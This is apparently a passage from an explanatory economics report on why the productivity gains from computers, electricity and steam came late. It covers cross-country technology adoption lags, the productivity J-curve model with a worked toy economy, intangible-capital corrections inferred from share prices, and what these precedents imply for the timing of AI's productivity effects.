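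Reorganisation can also reduce output while it is under way. Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, included this adjustment cost in growth accounting and estimated that computers had reduced growth ever since the mid-1970s. In his model, their contribution would become positive, at about half a percentage point a year, only after the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel found this implausible because the model implied that spending on training and support would drop sharply after the boom, whereas even old computer systems need constant attention. In the 2007 paper with Stiroh, they used a more conventional estimate of the cost of installing equipment and found that it reduced growth by only about 0.1 points a year in 1995–2000.

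### The surge of 1995–2004

American productivity growth roughly doubled in 1995, and the effect of computers finally appeared in the statistics. According to Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), computer prices fell by nearly 28% a year from 1995 to 1998. Hardware's contribution to economic growth reached 0.46 percentage points a year, more than five times its earlier level.

*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) divides growth in output per hour into its sources. The table groups the paper's estimates for American businesses outside farming, in percentage points a year.

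| Source of growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT (more hardware, software and communication equipment per hour worked) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT (TFP growth in the industries that produce it) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP growth in all other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other sources | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

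IT accounts for about half of the 1995 acceleration in productivity, with using IT and making it contributing almost equally. Slow reorganisation does not explain the gains from making IT well, because they came largely from rapid progress in manufacturing computer chips. When chips get much cheaper but the inputs used to make them do not, economists infer that chip makers are producing more from the same inputs. In the late 1990s, chip prices also fell because makers accepted thinner profit margins, so the estimate for making IT may be somewhat too high.

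The economist Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that making computers explained the entire acceleration and that using them had added nothing. He agreed with Oliner and Sichel that computer makers had added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, but he attributed much of the rest to a booming economy, which tends to raise output per hour temporarily. Revised data later raised his estimate of the lasting acceleration from 0.3 to 0.5 points, which left some room for gains outside computer making.

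TFP growth in all other industries is the part of the surge that best matches David's theory, and its timing roughly fits too. In Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh's figures, it contributed 0.36 percentage points a year in 1995–2000 and 1.17 points in 2000–06, while the total contribution of IT fell from 1.84 to 1.12 points. Firms bought computers heavily in the late 1990s, and productivity in the wider economy rose most after the buying slowed, as one would expect if firms needed a few years to learn how to use the computers.

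Another explanation for the later gains, proposed by Gordon, is that firms cut costs after their profits fell. Oliner and colleagues found some support for this: the industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years, and IT capital was no longer linked to which industries improved. The gains from cost cutting were probably one-off. Counting intangible capital (lasting assets without physical form, such as business processes) also makes the later acceleration look smaller and the gains of the late 1990s look larger. So learning to use computers may have contributed, but the industry data do not show that it was the main cause.

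### The return to slow growth

Few forecasters expected the surge to end so soon. The four outside forecasts from 2007 that Byrne and his co-authors later collected had an average of 2.3% a year for labour productivity growth. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected around 2.5% a year for the next decade. Productivity actually grew 1.56% a year from 2004 to 2012, the same rate as before the surge, and the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis.

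Gordon concluded that the computer revolution was mostly over and had raised productivity growth for only about a decade. Byrne and colleagues agreed that the boost had faded but thought a second one was possible, because chips were still improving quickly and mobile devices were new. Chad Syverson, commenting on their work in *Will history repeat itself?*, pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed partway through electrification and then picked up again. A second boost was a reasonable hope in 2013, but growth stayed slow through the 2010s. Gordon was right that the boom was short, though computing may still contribute more later.

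*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) raised doubts about the boom itself. It compared 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009, ranking them by the share of their investment that went on computers. An industry one standard deviation above the average gained about 10% more in output per worker each decade, but almost all of this came from industries that made computers. Among the other 359 industries, heavy computer users gained an extra few percent at most in the late 1990s, and this advantage had disappeared by 2009.

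They then tried a different measure, the use of 17 advanced technologies such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 industries. By this measure, the heavy users did pull ahead in the 1980s and 1990s, but they gained little more after 1999. Their output was also falling relative to other industries, and their output per worker rose only because employment fell faster. This is strange if computers were making production cheaper, since lower costs should normally help an industry sell more.

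Foreign competition unrelated to IT may have shrunk some of these industries, and a benefit that every industry shared would not show up in the comparison. The comparison also covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out retail and wholesale trade, where Bloom and his co-authors found large differences in how well firms used IT. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge that the gains may have come elsewhere. Even so, their results are a serious problem for the claim that computers eventually transformed productivity wherever firms used them heavily.

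### What survives of the lag explanation

Slow adoption is a well-supported explanation for the paradox. Intel introduced its first microprocessor in 1971, 24 years before productivity growth picked up, and for most of that time there were too few computers to have a large effect, however well firms used them.

There is also fairly good evidence of a productivity lag inside firms, where the gains from computers grew over several years and depended on changes in how people worked. It is much less certain how far this explains the national surge. At most, reorganisation might explain part of the TFP gains outside the IT industries, since cost cutting also contributed to them, and perhaps some of the return on the equipment itself.

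The idea that the gains come with time alone is the weakest explanation, because they did not come in Europe. According to figures that Bloom and colleagues cite, growth in American GDP per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–95 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while European growth fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. Europe did about as well as the United States in making IT but fell behind in the industries that used it most. Part of the reason was slower adoption, since European firms had less IT capital per hour worked. But they could buy the same computers at similar prices, and Europe still had not had a similar surge more than a decade after the American one began.

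## How long are adoption lags, and have they shortened?

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and the best evidence on both comes from the United States. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. The technologies include steamships, railways, cars, the telegraph, electricity, personal computers and the internet.

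### Inferring a date from a curve

Most countries have no good record of when a technology first came into use, but they often have records of how much of it they had each year, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of computers. Comin and Hobijn infer the adoption date from the curve of these amounts over time. In their model, the logarithm of the amount in use depends on national income, a steady trend and a term proportional to ln(*t* − *T*), where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. The slope of that term is proportional to 1/(*t* − *T*), so the term rises ten times as fast five years after adoption as it does fifty years after. If a country's curve is still flattening quickly, the country probably adopted the technology recently.

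Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft uses merchant steamships as an example. The estimated adoption lag, counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, is 25 years for the United States, 80 for Argentina, 113 for Japan and 171 for Nigeria. The curve fits Japan's data badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. In the draft, the remaining estimates have a mean lag of 47 years and a median of 35, so some very long lags pull up the average.

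Newer technologies have spread faster. In the draft, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started long before the internet.

Some of the recent fall is probably an artefact of the data, which end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten years of observations for each country. They date the internet to 1983, so their internet sample includes only countries whose records began by about 1993 and leaves out those with lags much longer than ten years. This can't explain the fall among nineteenth-century technologies, which had plenty of time to reach every country. But it is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend, which would also soon imply negative lags.

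### Early arrival, light use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 42 years, with a range from 130 years for cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. They also estimated intensity of use, which is roughly how much a country uses a technology after adopting it, adjusted for the country's income.

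The gap in adoption lags between Western and other countries has narrowed, but the gap in how intensively they use technologies has widened. The regressions imply that a technology invented in 1820 would reach Western countries after about 37 years and other countries after 79. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrinks from 42 years to about 3. Intensity of use outside the West, however, falls from 55% of the Western level for the 1820 technology to 24% for the 1983 one.

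Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in adoption lags and intensity account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. The lags mattered most in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth. Poorer countries were therefore getting new technologies sooner but still falling further behind in productivity. The calculation relies heavily on their model and doesn't explain why intensity diverged, but it is strong evidence that a technology's arrival is not a sign that its benefits are close.

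*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. The lag for 4G mobile networks is only two years, but that figure is based on how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Recent technologies that require a lot of equipment have been much slower. Solar power took 56 years on average, counting from the silicon cell of 1954. Electric cars took 37 years, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but they were on the road before 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century.

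### Steam

None of these studies directly measures the productivity lag that follows adoption, which economists have to study one technology at a time. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) found that steam's effect on British growth peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's engine. The table gives estimates from Crafts's 2003 working paper of how many percentage points steam added to annual labour productivity growth.

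| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

From 1800 to 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income, so they added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth (3.9 × 0.004). Computers barely affected growth in the 1980s because their share of income was also small.

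There were few engines because water power was still cheaper for many purposes. Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam did not catch up with water power until 1830. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 in 1870. The big improvement was high-pressure steam, which used 60% less coal than Watt's engine. It needed stronger boilers, and mills could not use it economically until the 1840s.

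Steam was slow to spread largely because the engine itself took so long to become good. American factory owners in 1900, by contrast, could already buy a workable electric motor, but their buildings were designed for shafts. Steam is therefore weak evidence that reorganisation takes decades, and a forecaster who expects AI to improve quickly has a reason to give it less weight.

Crafts's estimates leave out spillovers, meaning benefits to firms that did not own the engines. He thinks these were also larger after 1850, so including them would leave the timing much the same.

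Crafts also compared steam with computers and communication equipment, which added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90. Steam never added as much. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which may account for almost 0.2 points of the difference, but computers would still be ahead without this adjustment. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from computers so soon.

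### Comparing electricity and computers

The cross-country estimates suggest that newer technologies spread faster, but within American industry computers seem to have spread more slowly than electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of each era to the year when the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT. Electricity's spread through factories stopped accelerating around 1905, 11 years into its era, while IT's spread did so around 1997, after 26 years. Electricity also reached nearly all manufacturing industries at about the same time, whereas some industries made little use of IT until after 1985.

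This is surprising, because computers improved so much faster. Relative to consumer prices, the price of computers fell by a factor of about 10,000 after 1960, while that of electricity fell by a factor of 10 over the twentieth century. One explanation Jovanovic and Rousseau offer is that falling prices encourage buyers to wait. If a $10,000 system will cost $5,000 next year, a firm that expects to save $3,000 a year with it is better off waiting.

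The comparison is loose, though, because Jovanovic and Rousseau measure electricity as a share of horsepower and IT as a share of all capital, including buildings, so the IT share was bound to look small. When they counted households instead, they found that electricity and personal computers spread at similar speeds.

They concluded that the two eras were alike in most important ways and expected faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. American productivity growth slowed around the time they published.

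Syverson's *Will history repeat itself?* compares labour productivity in the electrification era with its more recent path. The slowdown of 2004–12 falls at roughly the same stage as the earlier slowdown. Growth recovered after the earlier one, so a slowdown partway through a technology's adoption does not necessarily mean that the technology is exhausted.

The similarity between the productivity curves of the electricity and computer eras is not enough to predict another acceleration. The alignment of the curves depends on the start dates chosen. Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates imply a shift of 77 years, but starting electricity with Edison's New York power station of 1882 makes it 89. Labour productivity also responds to everything else in the economy, and both periods include a financial crisis. The electricity curve would have predicted faster growth soon after 2012, but growth did not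 pick up until about 2022. That could be the predicted acceleration arriving late, but the curves can't show whether it comes from computers, AI or something else.

### When does the clock start?

The next table lists the main precedents. Its date for the wide use of computers comes from *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), which reports that computers' share of American business equipment levelled off at about 5% by the late 1980s.

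| Technology | Invention | Wide use | Measured gain | Years from invention to gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1769, Watt's patent | 1830, equal to water power | from about 1850 | 81 | Crafts |
| Electricity (US factories) | 1882, Edison's power station | 1919, about half of factory power | from 1919 | 37 | Comin and Hobijn; Devine; David and Wright |
| Computers (US) | 1971, microprocessor | late 1980s, 5% of business equipment | from 1995 | 24 | Jovanovic and Rousseau; Syverson; Byrne and colleagues |
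| Internet | 1983, common network protocol | by 1998, half of the countries studied | no separate estimate | – | Comin and Hobijn |

"Wide use" means something different in each row, and the choice of measure matters even for a single technology. Electricity supplied about half of American factory power in 1919, but Syverson notes that more than half of factories still had no electricity, presumably because the big ones switched first. The table gives no date for the internet's productivity gain because its effects are part of the general IT surge of 1995–2004.

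The steady decline in lags from 81 to 37 to 24 years disappears with other reasonable starting dates. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1% rule, electricity took 25 years and computers 24. If computing began with the electronic computers of the mid-1940s, it took about 50 years, longer than electricity. Steam's lag would be 138 years if counted from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built the engine that Watt later improved. There is good evidence that adoption lags have shortened, but these cases can't show whether the full wait for a productivity gain has shortened too.

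AI has at least four plausible starting dates. A workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name in 1956. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds each historical lag to each date.

| AI's starting date | With the computer lag (24 years) | With the electricity lag (37 years) | With the steam lag (81 years) |
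|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1980 | 1993 | 2037 |
| 2012 | 2036 | 2049 | 2093 |
| 2017 | 2041 | 2054 | 2098 |
| 2022 | 2046 | 2059 | 2103 |

The predictions run from 1980 to 2103. Starting from 1956 gives predictions of 1980 and 1993, when AI clearly didn't raise national productivity. But a method that allows dropping a starting date because its predictions failed can fit almost any outcome. Even without 1956, the predictions range from 2036 to 2103.

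A better approach is to measure each lag from the AI event that most resembles its historical starting point. Edison's power station was a first commercial service, so its closest match is arguably ChatGPT, which gives a prediction of 2059. The microprocessor was a component that made an existing kind of machine much cheaper and more useful, so its closest match is perhaps the transformer, which gives 2041. These matches are debatable, and the two predictions are still 18 years apart.

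The length of a lag also depends on the starting date. The first major railway line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and in the next two decades railways added more to annual productivity growth than stationary steam engines did in any period. The lag was therefore short if measured from the opening of that line, but long if measured from Watt's steam engine. Some uses of AI could likewise raise productivity quickly even if AI as a whole is slow to do so.

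### Three cases, all of them successes

If the three lags in the table were random draws from the same distribution, and their logarithms followed a bell curve, the 95% prediction range for a fourth technology's lag would be about 2 to 890 years. The evidence is even weaker than these assumptions imply, because the cases overlap (computers run on electricity) and come from only two countries.

All three technologies also succeeded. Comin and Mestieri selected their 25 technologies from a database of 104, keeping major ones with good data for both rich and poor countries, and they assume these are representative. A technology that never spread is unlikely to meet those conditions. In a 2018 talk, *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, Syverson listed "false hopes" among the possible explanations for weak growth and said that some past technologies had certainly disappointed. Supersonic airliners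 are an example. In 1980, four years after Concorde's first commercial flights, an enthusiast could have cited the dynamo's slow adoption to argue that supersonic travel just needed more time, but Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and nothing replaced it. Historical lags can help a forecaster estimate when a technology will produce gains if it succeeds, but the forecaster needs separate evidence that it will succeed.

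Selection can also make lags look too long. Economists studied electricity and computers closely because their gains came puzzlingly late. A technology that produced gains immediately would not have been puzzling, so it is less likely to appear in a list of precedents.

### Faster adoption and faster gains

The decline in adoption lags shortens only part of the wait for productivity gains. If a firm gets a technology ten years sooner but needs just as long to reorganise, its gains come only ten years sooner. Applying the decline of 4.3 years per decade to the entire 24-year wait for computers would shorten it by 22 years for a technology invented in 2022, and would mistakenly imply that AI's gains arrived in 2024.

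Earlier adoption may not bring productivity gains forward by the same amount. A firm that adopts early often gets a cruder version, and may have to reorganise again when a better one appears. Adoption can also be quick because trying the technology costs very little. A factory owner who bought motors in 1900 had spent enough to have a strong reason to make them profitable, but a firm can now count as an adopter after a few employees open an account.

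## How does the productivity J-curve work?

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson devised the productivity J-curve to show how reorganising around a new technology distorts official productivity figures. Measured TFP growth understates true growth while firms are building intangible capital, because statisticians do not count most of that capital as output. It overstates true growth later, when the capital helps to produce goods and services that statisticians do count.

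The name comes from trade economics. When a country's currency loses value, its imports cost more immediately but buyers change their habits slowly, so the trade balance gets worse before it gets better, and a graph of it looks like a J. The productivity J-curve plots the error in measured productivity growth. In the early phase, measured productivity grows more slowly than true productivity. It can also fall, as The Decoder's news report *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* describes, but the model doesn't require this. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes the curve more exactly, as an error in measuring TFP.

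### A toy economy

Suppose an economy makes 100 units of goods a year with a fixed number of workers and machines. For five years, its firms take some workers off production to redesign how the firms operate. Those workers would have made 4 units of goods a year, and the know-how they create instead is also worth 4 units a year. Statisticians count only the 96 units of goods still being made, but true output is still 100 units because it includes the know-how.

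After five years the firms own 20 units of know-how, and everyone goes back to making goods. The know-how yields 12% a year, or 2.4 units, so output rises to 102.4.

| | Before | Each redesign year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 96 | 102.4 |
| New know-how | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 102.4 |
| Output due to know-how | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Measured TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 96 | 102.4 |
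| True TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Labour and machines never change, so measured TFP changes by the same percentage as measured output. It falls by 4% in the first year of the redesign, stays flat for four years and then rises by 6.7%. True TFP stays constant throughout, because the extra 2.4 units of output come from an extra input, just as they would if the firms had spent the same 20 units on machines. Someone who saw only the official figures would wrongly conclude that productivity had slumped and then boomed.

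Most of the rebound comes from workers going back to making goods. Measured output rises by 6.4 units a year when the redesign ends, and their return accounts for 4 of those units. The new know-how adds the other 2.4, so it takes more than eight years to make up for the 20 units of goods that the economy gave up.

The example is simplified. Real know-how goes out of date, starts to raise output before a redesign is complete, and may be worth more or less than it cost. Firms also start and finish their redesigns at different times, which smooths the slump and the boom into a curve. The example assumes a 12% return and no true efficiency gain from the new technology. In a real economy, true TFP would probably be rising for other reasons throughout, and the J-curve would be a measurement error added to that trend.

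### The model in symbols

In symbols, standard growth accounting starts from:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

Here *Y* is measured output, *K* is the stock of measured capital, *L* is labour and *A* is TFP. *F* stands for the way capital and labour combine, and doubling both of them doubles output. Let *g*(*Y*) mean the growth rate of *Y*, and likewise for the other letters. Let *s*(*K*) and *s*(*L*) be the shares of measured output that go to the owners of capital and to workers. As before, these shares serve as weights, and TFP growth is the residual:

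*g*(*A*) = *g*(*Y*) − *s*(*K*) × *g*(*K*) − *s*(*L*) × *g*(*L*)

To add the assets that statisticians miss, let *H* be the value of the hidden intangible investment that firms make in a year, *U* the stock of hidden assets they have built up, and *B* true TFP. Then:

*Y* + *H* = *B* × *G*(*K*, *L*, *U*)

The left side is true output. On the right, *G* relates inputs to output as *F* does, but it also includes the hidden stock of intangible assets as an input. Intangible assets appear on both sides because firms both make and use them.

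Two more symbols complete the model. Let *h* be hidden investment's share of true output, which is *H* ÷ (*Y* + *H*), and let *s*(*U*) be the return on the hidden stock as a share of measured output. If the price of hidden investment stays constant relative to other prices, true output grows by (1 − *h*) × *g*(*Y*) + *h* × *g*(*H*). Subtracting the contributions of all three inputs leaves true TFP growth. The input shares are shares of measured output, so multiplying them by (1 − *h*) turns them into shares of true output:

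*g*(*B*) = (1 − *h*) × *g*(*Y*) + *h* × *g*(*H*) − (1 − *h*) × [*s*(*K*) × *g*(*K*) + *s*(*L*) × *g*(*L*) + *s*(*U*) × *g*(*U*)]

The error in the official figure is measured growth minus true growth, which simplifies to:

*g*(*A*) − *g*(*B*) = (1 − *h*) × *s*(*U*) × *g*(*U*) − *h* × [*g*(*H*) − *g*(*A*)]

The part containing *H* is the output error. When hidden investment grows quickly, statisticians miss a growing part of what the economy makes, so measured growth is too low. The part containing *U* is the input error. When the hidden stock is large and growing, statisticians count its contribution as TFP, so measured growth is too high.

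The algebra doesn't require the output error to come first, but Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson give an economic reason to expect it. Firms have to build an asset before they can use it, so a new technology begins with a lot of hidden investment and hardly any hidden stock.

Real data need a further adjustment, because statisticians can rarely observe what capital earns. They usually subtract wages from output and treat the remainder as capital's share, although some of it is really the return on hidden assets. The three economists allow for this and also assume that the hidden stock grows as fast as other capital. True growth then becomes:

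*g*(*B*) = (1 − *h*) × *g*(*A*) + *h* × [*g*(*H*) − *g*(*K*)]

Suppose hidden investment is 10% of true output and grows by 8% a year, while capital grows by 3% and measured TFP by 1%. True TFP growth is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 1.4%, so the official figure is 0.4 points too low. If the growth of hidden investment slows to 3%, true TFP growth is 0.9% and the official figure is 0.1 points too high. Whether the official figure is too low or too high therefore depends on how fast hidden investment is growing, and a country can have a lot of hidden investment with little error in its measured TFP growth.

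### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

The formula requires a figure for spending that nobody records, which Brynjolfsson and his co-authors infer from the stock market. Suppose two firms each own $100 million of buildings and machines, and one of them also owns $10 million of computers. If investors value the firm without computers at $100 million and the other at $200 million, each dollar of computers goes with $10 of market value. One of those dollars is the value of the computer itself. On this reasoning, the other nine are the value of the training, software and business processes that a rival would have to pay for to get the same use out of it. Economists call the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement cost of its assets Tobin's *q*.

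For research and development (R&D), Syverson and his co-authors could make this comparison directly, using almost 270,000 annual observations of listed American companies from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value, while a dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on what else they held constant.

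They had no similar data on each firm's computers and software, so they assumed a multiplier of 10 for both, based on older work. Brynjolfsson and Yang, in *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, studied more than 1,000 American firms over eight years and found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with up to $10 of market value. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, put the figure at about $12, with a standard error of $4. The 95% range is therefore roughly $4 to $20, so even if the method is sound, 10 is a rounded guess within a wide range.

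There is some direct evidence that the hidden costs are large. *Remarks* (Hall, Lev and colleagues, 2005), a set of short conference talks, includes results from Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's interviews with the managers of 91 big computer projects. Hardware made up 11% of the initial cost and software 18%. The rest went on work such as redesigning processes and training employees, and firms mostly recorded this spending as a current expense.

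### The corrected American figures

The correction for R&D is small, with true TFP 1.6% below the official level at the end of 2017. American firms have invested in R&D steadily for decades, so the output error and the input error roughly cancel, even though the hidden assets are large.

Computer hardware makes a larger difference. With a multiplier of 10, corrected TFP was 3.2% above the official level at the end of 2016. Most of that gap opened in the 1990s. Hardware investment later slowed, and official figures slightly overstated growth for parts of the next two decades, as the model predicts for a maturing technology.

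Software has the largest effect, about 12.4% by the start of 2017. The hidden investment that went with it lowered measured growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year at the end of the 1990s, by almost nothing in 2010, and by 0.3 points in 2016. In the published version of the paper, Syverson and his co-authors combine hardware and software and find that TFP was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. That gap built up over many years, so the error in any one year's growth is much smaller.

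### A deeper slowdown

American productivity growth fell after 2004, and hidden investment seemed a plausible reason. If firms were building assets that statisticians could not measure, true growth might have stayed strong. The next table gives average annual TFP growth before and after correcting for that investment.

| | 1995–2004 | 2005–17 | Slowdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official TFP growth | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 |
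| Corrected TFP growth | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 |
| Added by the correction (points) | 0.57 | 0.31 | |

The correction raises growth in both periods, but more in the earlier one, so the slowdown gets larger. The correction for 2005–17 would have to be 1.8 percentage points a year, almost six times the estimate, to eliminate the slowdown. Syverson and his co-authors also calculate that if official TFP had kept growing at its earlier rate, American GDP would have been about $3.5 trillion higher at the end of 2017. By their estimates, hidden investment accounts for none of that shortfall.

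The software estimates imply that statisticians were missing the most growth in the late 1990s, when official productivity growth was unusually strong. Hidden investment can evidently surge during a boom in the official figures, because other things were raising productivity at the time, such as rapid progress in making computer chips. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the J-curve to explain away weak official growth, which may simply reflect weak actual growth.

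The correction assumes that the multiplier for software stayed at 10 for half a century. If a dollar of software needed more reorganisation after 2004 than before, the correction for the later years should be larger. The three economists mention this possibility but do not estimate whether it happened. Their yearly estimates for R&D vary a lot, so there is no good reason to think that the software multiplier was constant, but it could have either risen or fallen.

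### How reliable are the share prices?

The method depends on investors knowing what a firm's hidden assets are worth. Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, points out that on this reasoning Yahoo's intangible assets were worth more than $100 billion in 2000 and less than a third of that three years later, although the company had not lost most of its knowledge. In Hall and colleagues, the accounting professor Baruch Lev describes Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron was worth $70 billion in 2000 and was known as a business built on intangibles, but Lev found no significant R&D in its accounts and only twenty patents.

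Robert Hall generally trusts market prices and believes that American companies built large intangible assets in the 1990s. But his method of inferring capital from those prices implies that, in 1980, companies owned about half as much capital as they had bought. Their hidden assets would have to be negative, which makes no sense for training or know-how. Whatever lowered share prices in 1980 could presumably work in reverse in other years and make hidden assets look too large.

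Share prices also reflect the profits that firms earn because they face little competition. The J-curve model assumes competitive markets, so it leaves out these profits, which economists call rents. In *Rents and Intangible Capital*, Crouzet and Eberly (2023) divide the gap between firms' valuations and their investment into the value of intangible assets, rents from physical capital and rents from intangibles. They find that intangibles matter a good deal, especially in fast-growing sectors. The premium in share prices is therefore partly monopoly profit and partly investment that statisticians missed.

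Cummins valued firms using analysts' profit forecasts instead of stock prices. The study covered 253 large American firms in the 1990s and used a statistical technique to account for the fact that a rising valuation can lead a firm to buy more computers, as well as the reverse. In its preferred estimate, a dollar of computer investment was associated with $1.72 of firm value. The J-curve correction is roughly proportional to the hidden part of the multiplier (the amount above 1), so replacing 10 with 1.72 would cut the software correction from 12.4% to about 1%.

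Brynjolfsson and Hitt replied that intangible assets change slowly, so techniques that strip out whatever stays constant about a firm also strip out much of its know-how. In their data, one-year changes in computer capital gave a multiplier of about 1, while changes over more than three years gave one about as large as simple comparisons between firms did. Cummins accepts that the technique can miss lasting assets, so 1.72 may well be too low. But 10 isn't necessarily right either, because a firm's lasting strengths include good managers and popular products, which have little to do with its computers.

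Cummins also raises an objection that the reply does not address. If computers were a proxy for hidden organisational assets, adding a direct measure of organisation to the analysis should reduce the value attributed to computers. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang added such a measure in an early version of their work, and the value attributed to computers hardly changed.

Using a multiplier of 10 for hardware and again for software probably counts some assets twice. Hall suggested that much of the extra value attached to computers was database software. In the 91 projects, firms spent $29 of every $100 on hardware and software and $71 on everything else. A multiplier of 10 implies $9 of intangible assets for each dollar of hardware and software, or $261 in total, well over three times the $71 that managers reported. A successful project can be worth more than it cost, but the average project is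 unlikely to be worth that much more.

The assumption that hidden assets grow as fast as other capital adds to the overstatement. Software investment has usually grown faster than other investment, and the know-how that goes with it probably has too. If so, part of what appears as true TFP growth in the corrected series comes from growth in hidden assets.

The direction of the software correction is still believable, since firms clearly spend a lot on reorganising around their computers and statisticians miss most of that spending. The size is much less certain, and the 15.9% figure is near the top of what the evidence can support. A multiplier of 5 would give a correction of roughly 6%, and a multiplier of 2 would give between 1 and 2%.

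### Missing output and lost output

In the toy economy, measured output fell to 96 because workers were making know-how. Suppose instead that they stayed on the production line and output fell because they made mistakes with unfamiliar machines. Measured output would again be 96, but so would true output. The lost output is an adjustment cost, and better statistics would not recover it. Michael Kiley's estimate that computers held back growth from the mid-1970s was about adjustment costs of this kind.

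Goraya gives a more recent version of the argument in *The Rise of Intangible Capital and the Macroeconomic Implications*. Over the past three decades, American production has shifted towards software and other intangible capital, which has made it more costly for firms to adjust their investment. In Goraya's model, this shift can reduce productivity across the economy. If this explanation is right, some of the weak growth in the official figures is probably genuine.

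Share prices cannot show whether a difficult installation produced useful know-how or only delays, because in either case a firm that has been through it is worth more than one that still has to face it. Syverson and his co-authors accept this and treat past adjustment costs as a type of intangible asset. Cummins goes further and defines intangible capital as adjustment costs, meaning the difference in value between installed equipment and the same equipment in its box. In Cummins's example, Dell and Hewlett-Packard could buy identical computers, but Dell got more value from them because of its system for selling directly to customers.

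Treating the cost of disruption as an asset is reasonable when people learn something lasting from it, but treating all such costs this way has an odd result. If a technology became more disruptive to install, with no benefit to anyone, firms that had already installed it would be worth more relative to their recorded assets. The method would then produce a higher estimate of hidden investment, and possibly of true output.

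The right response depends on which of the two effects is larger. If the official figures are low mainly because they leave out new know-how, the economy is doing better than it appears, and the remedy is better measurement. If the main cause is that reorganisation disrupts production, the losses are real, and making reorganisation easier would raise true output.

### Forecasting with the curve

The dip lasts as long as hidden investment grows fast enough, which depends on the technology, the firms and the cost of borrowing. The model doesn't predict how long that will be. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that low interest rates could prolong the dip by encouraging slower-paying projects, but they leave timing to later research. Their estimates for software show that the process can be long. The gap between official and corrected TFP began to widen in the 1990s and was still widening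 when the data ended in 2017.

A dip also doesn't guarantee later gains. If the redesign in the toy economy were useless, measured output would be 96 for five years and then return to 100. During those five years, the official figures would be the same as if the redesign were about to succeed. The model assumes that investors value hidden assets correctly on average, so a forecaster who uses it to predict gains from a new technology is in effect relying on stock investors' predictions.

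Even a rise in measured productivity during the harvest phase may be weak evidence of how good the technology is. In the toy economy, measured TFP ended up 2.4% higher with no gain in true efficiency. A real general-purpose technology may also bring true gains, but the model explains only the measurement error.

These limits affect how far the curve can support claims about AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that the United States is entering the harvest phase. According to The Decoder, he estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and interprets the rise as a sign that earlier investment is beginning to produce returns.

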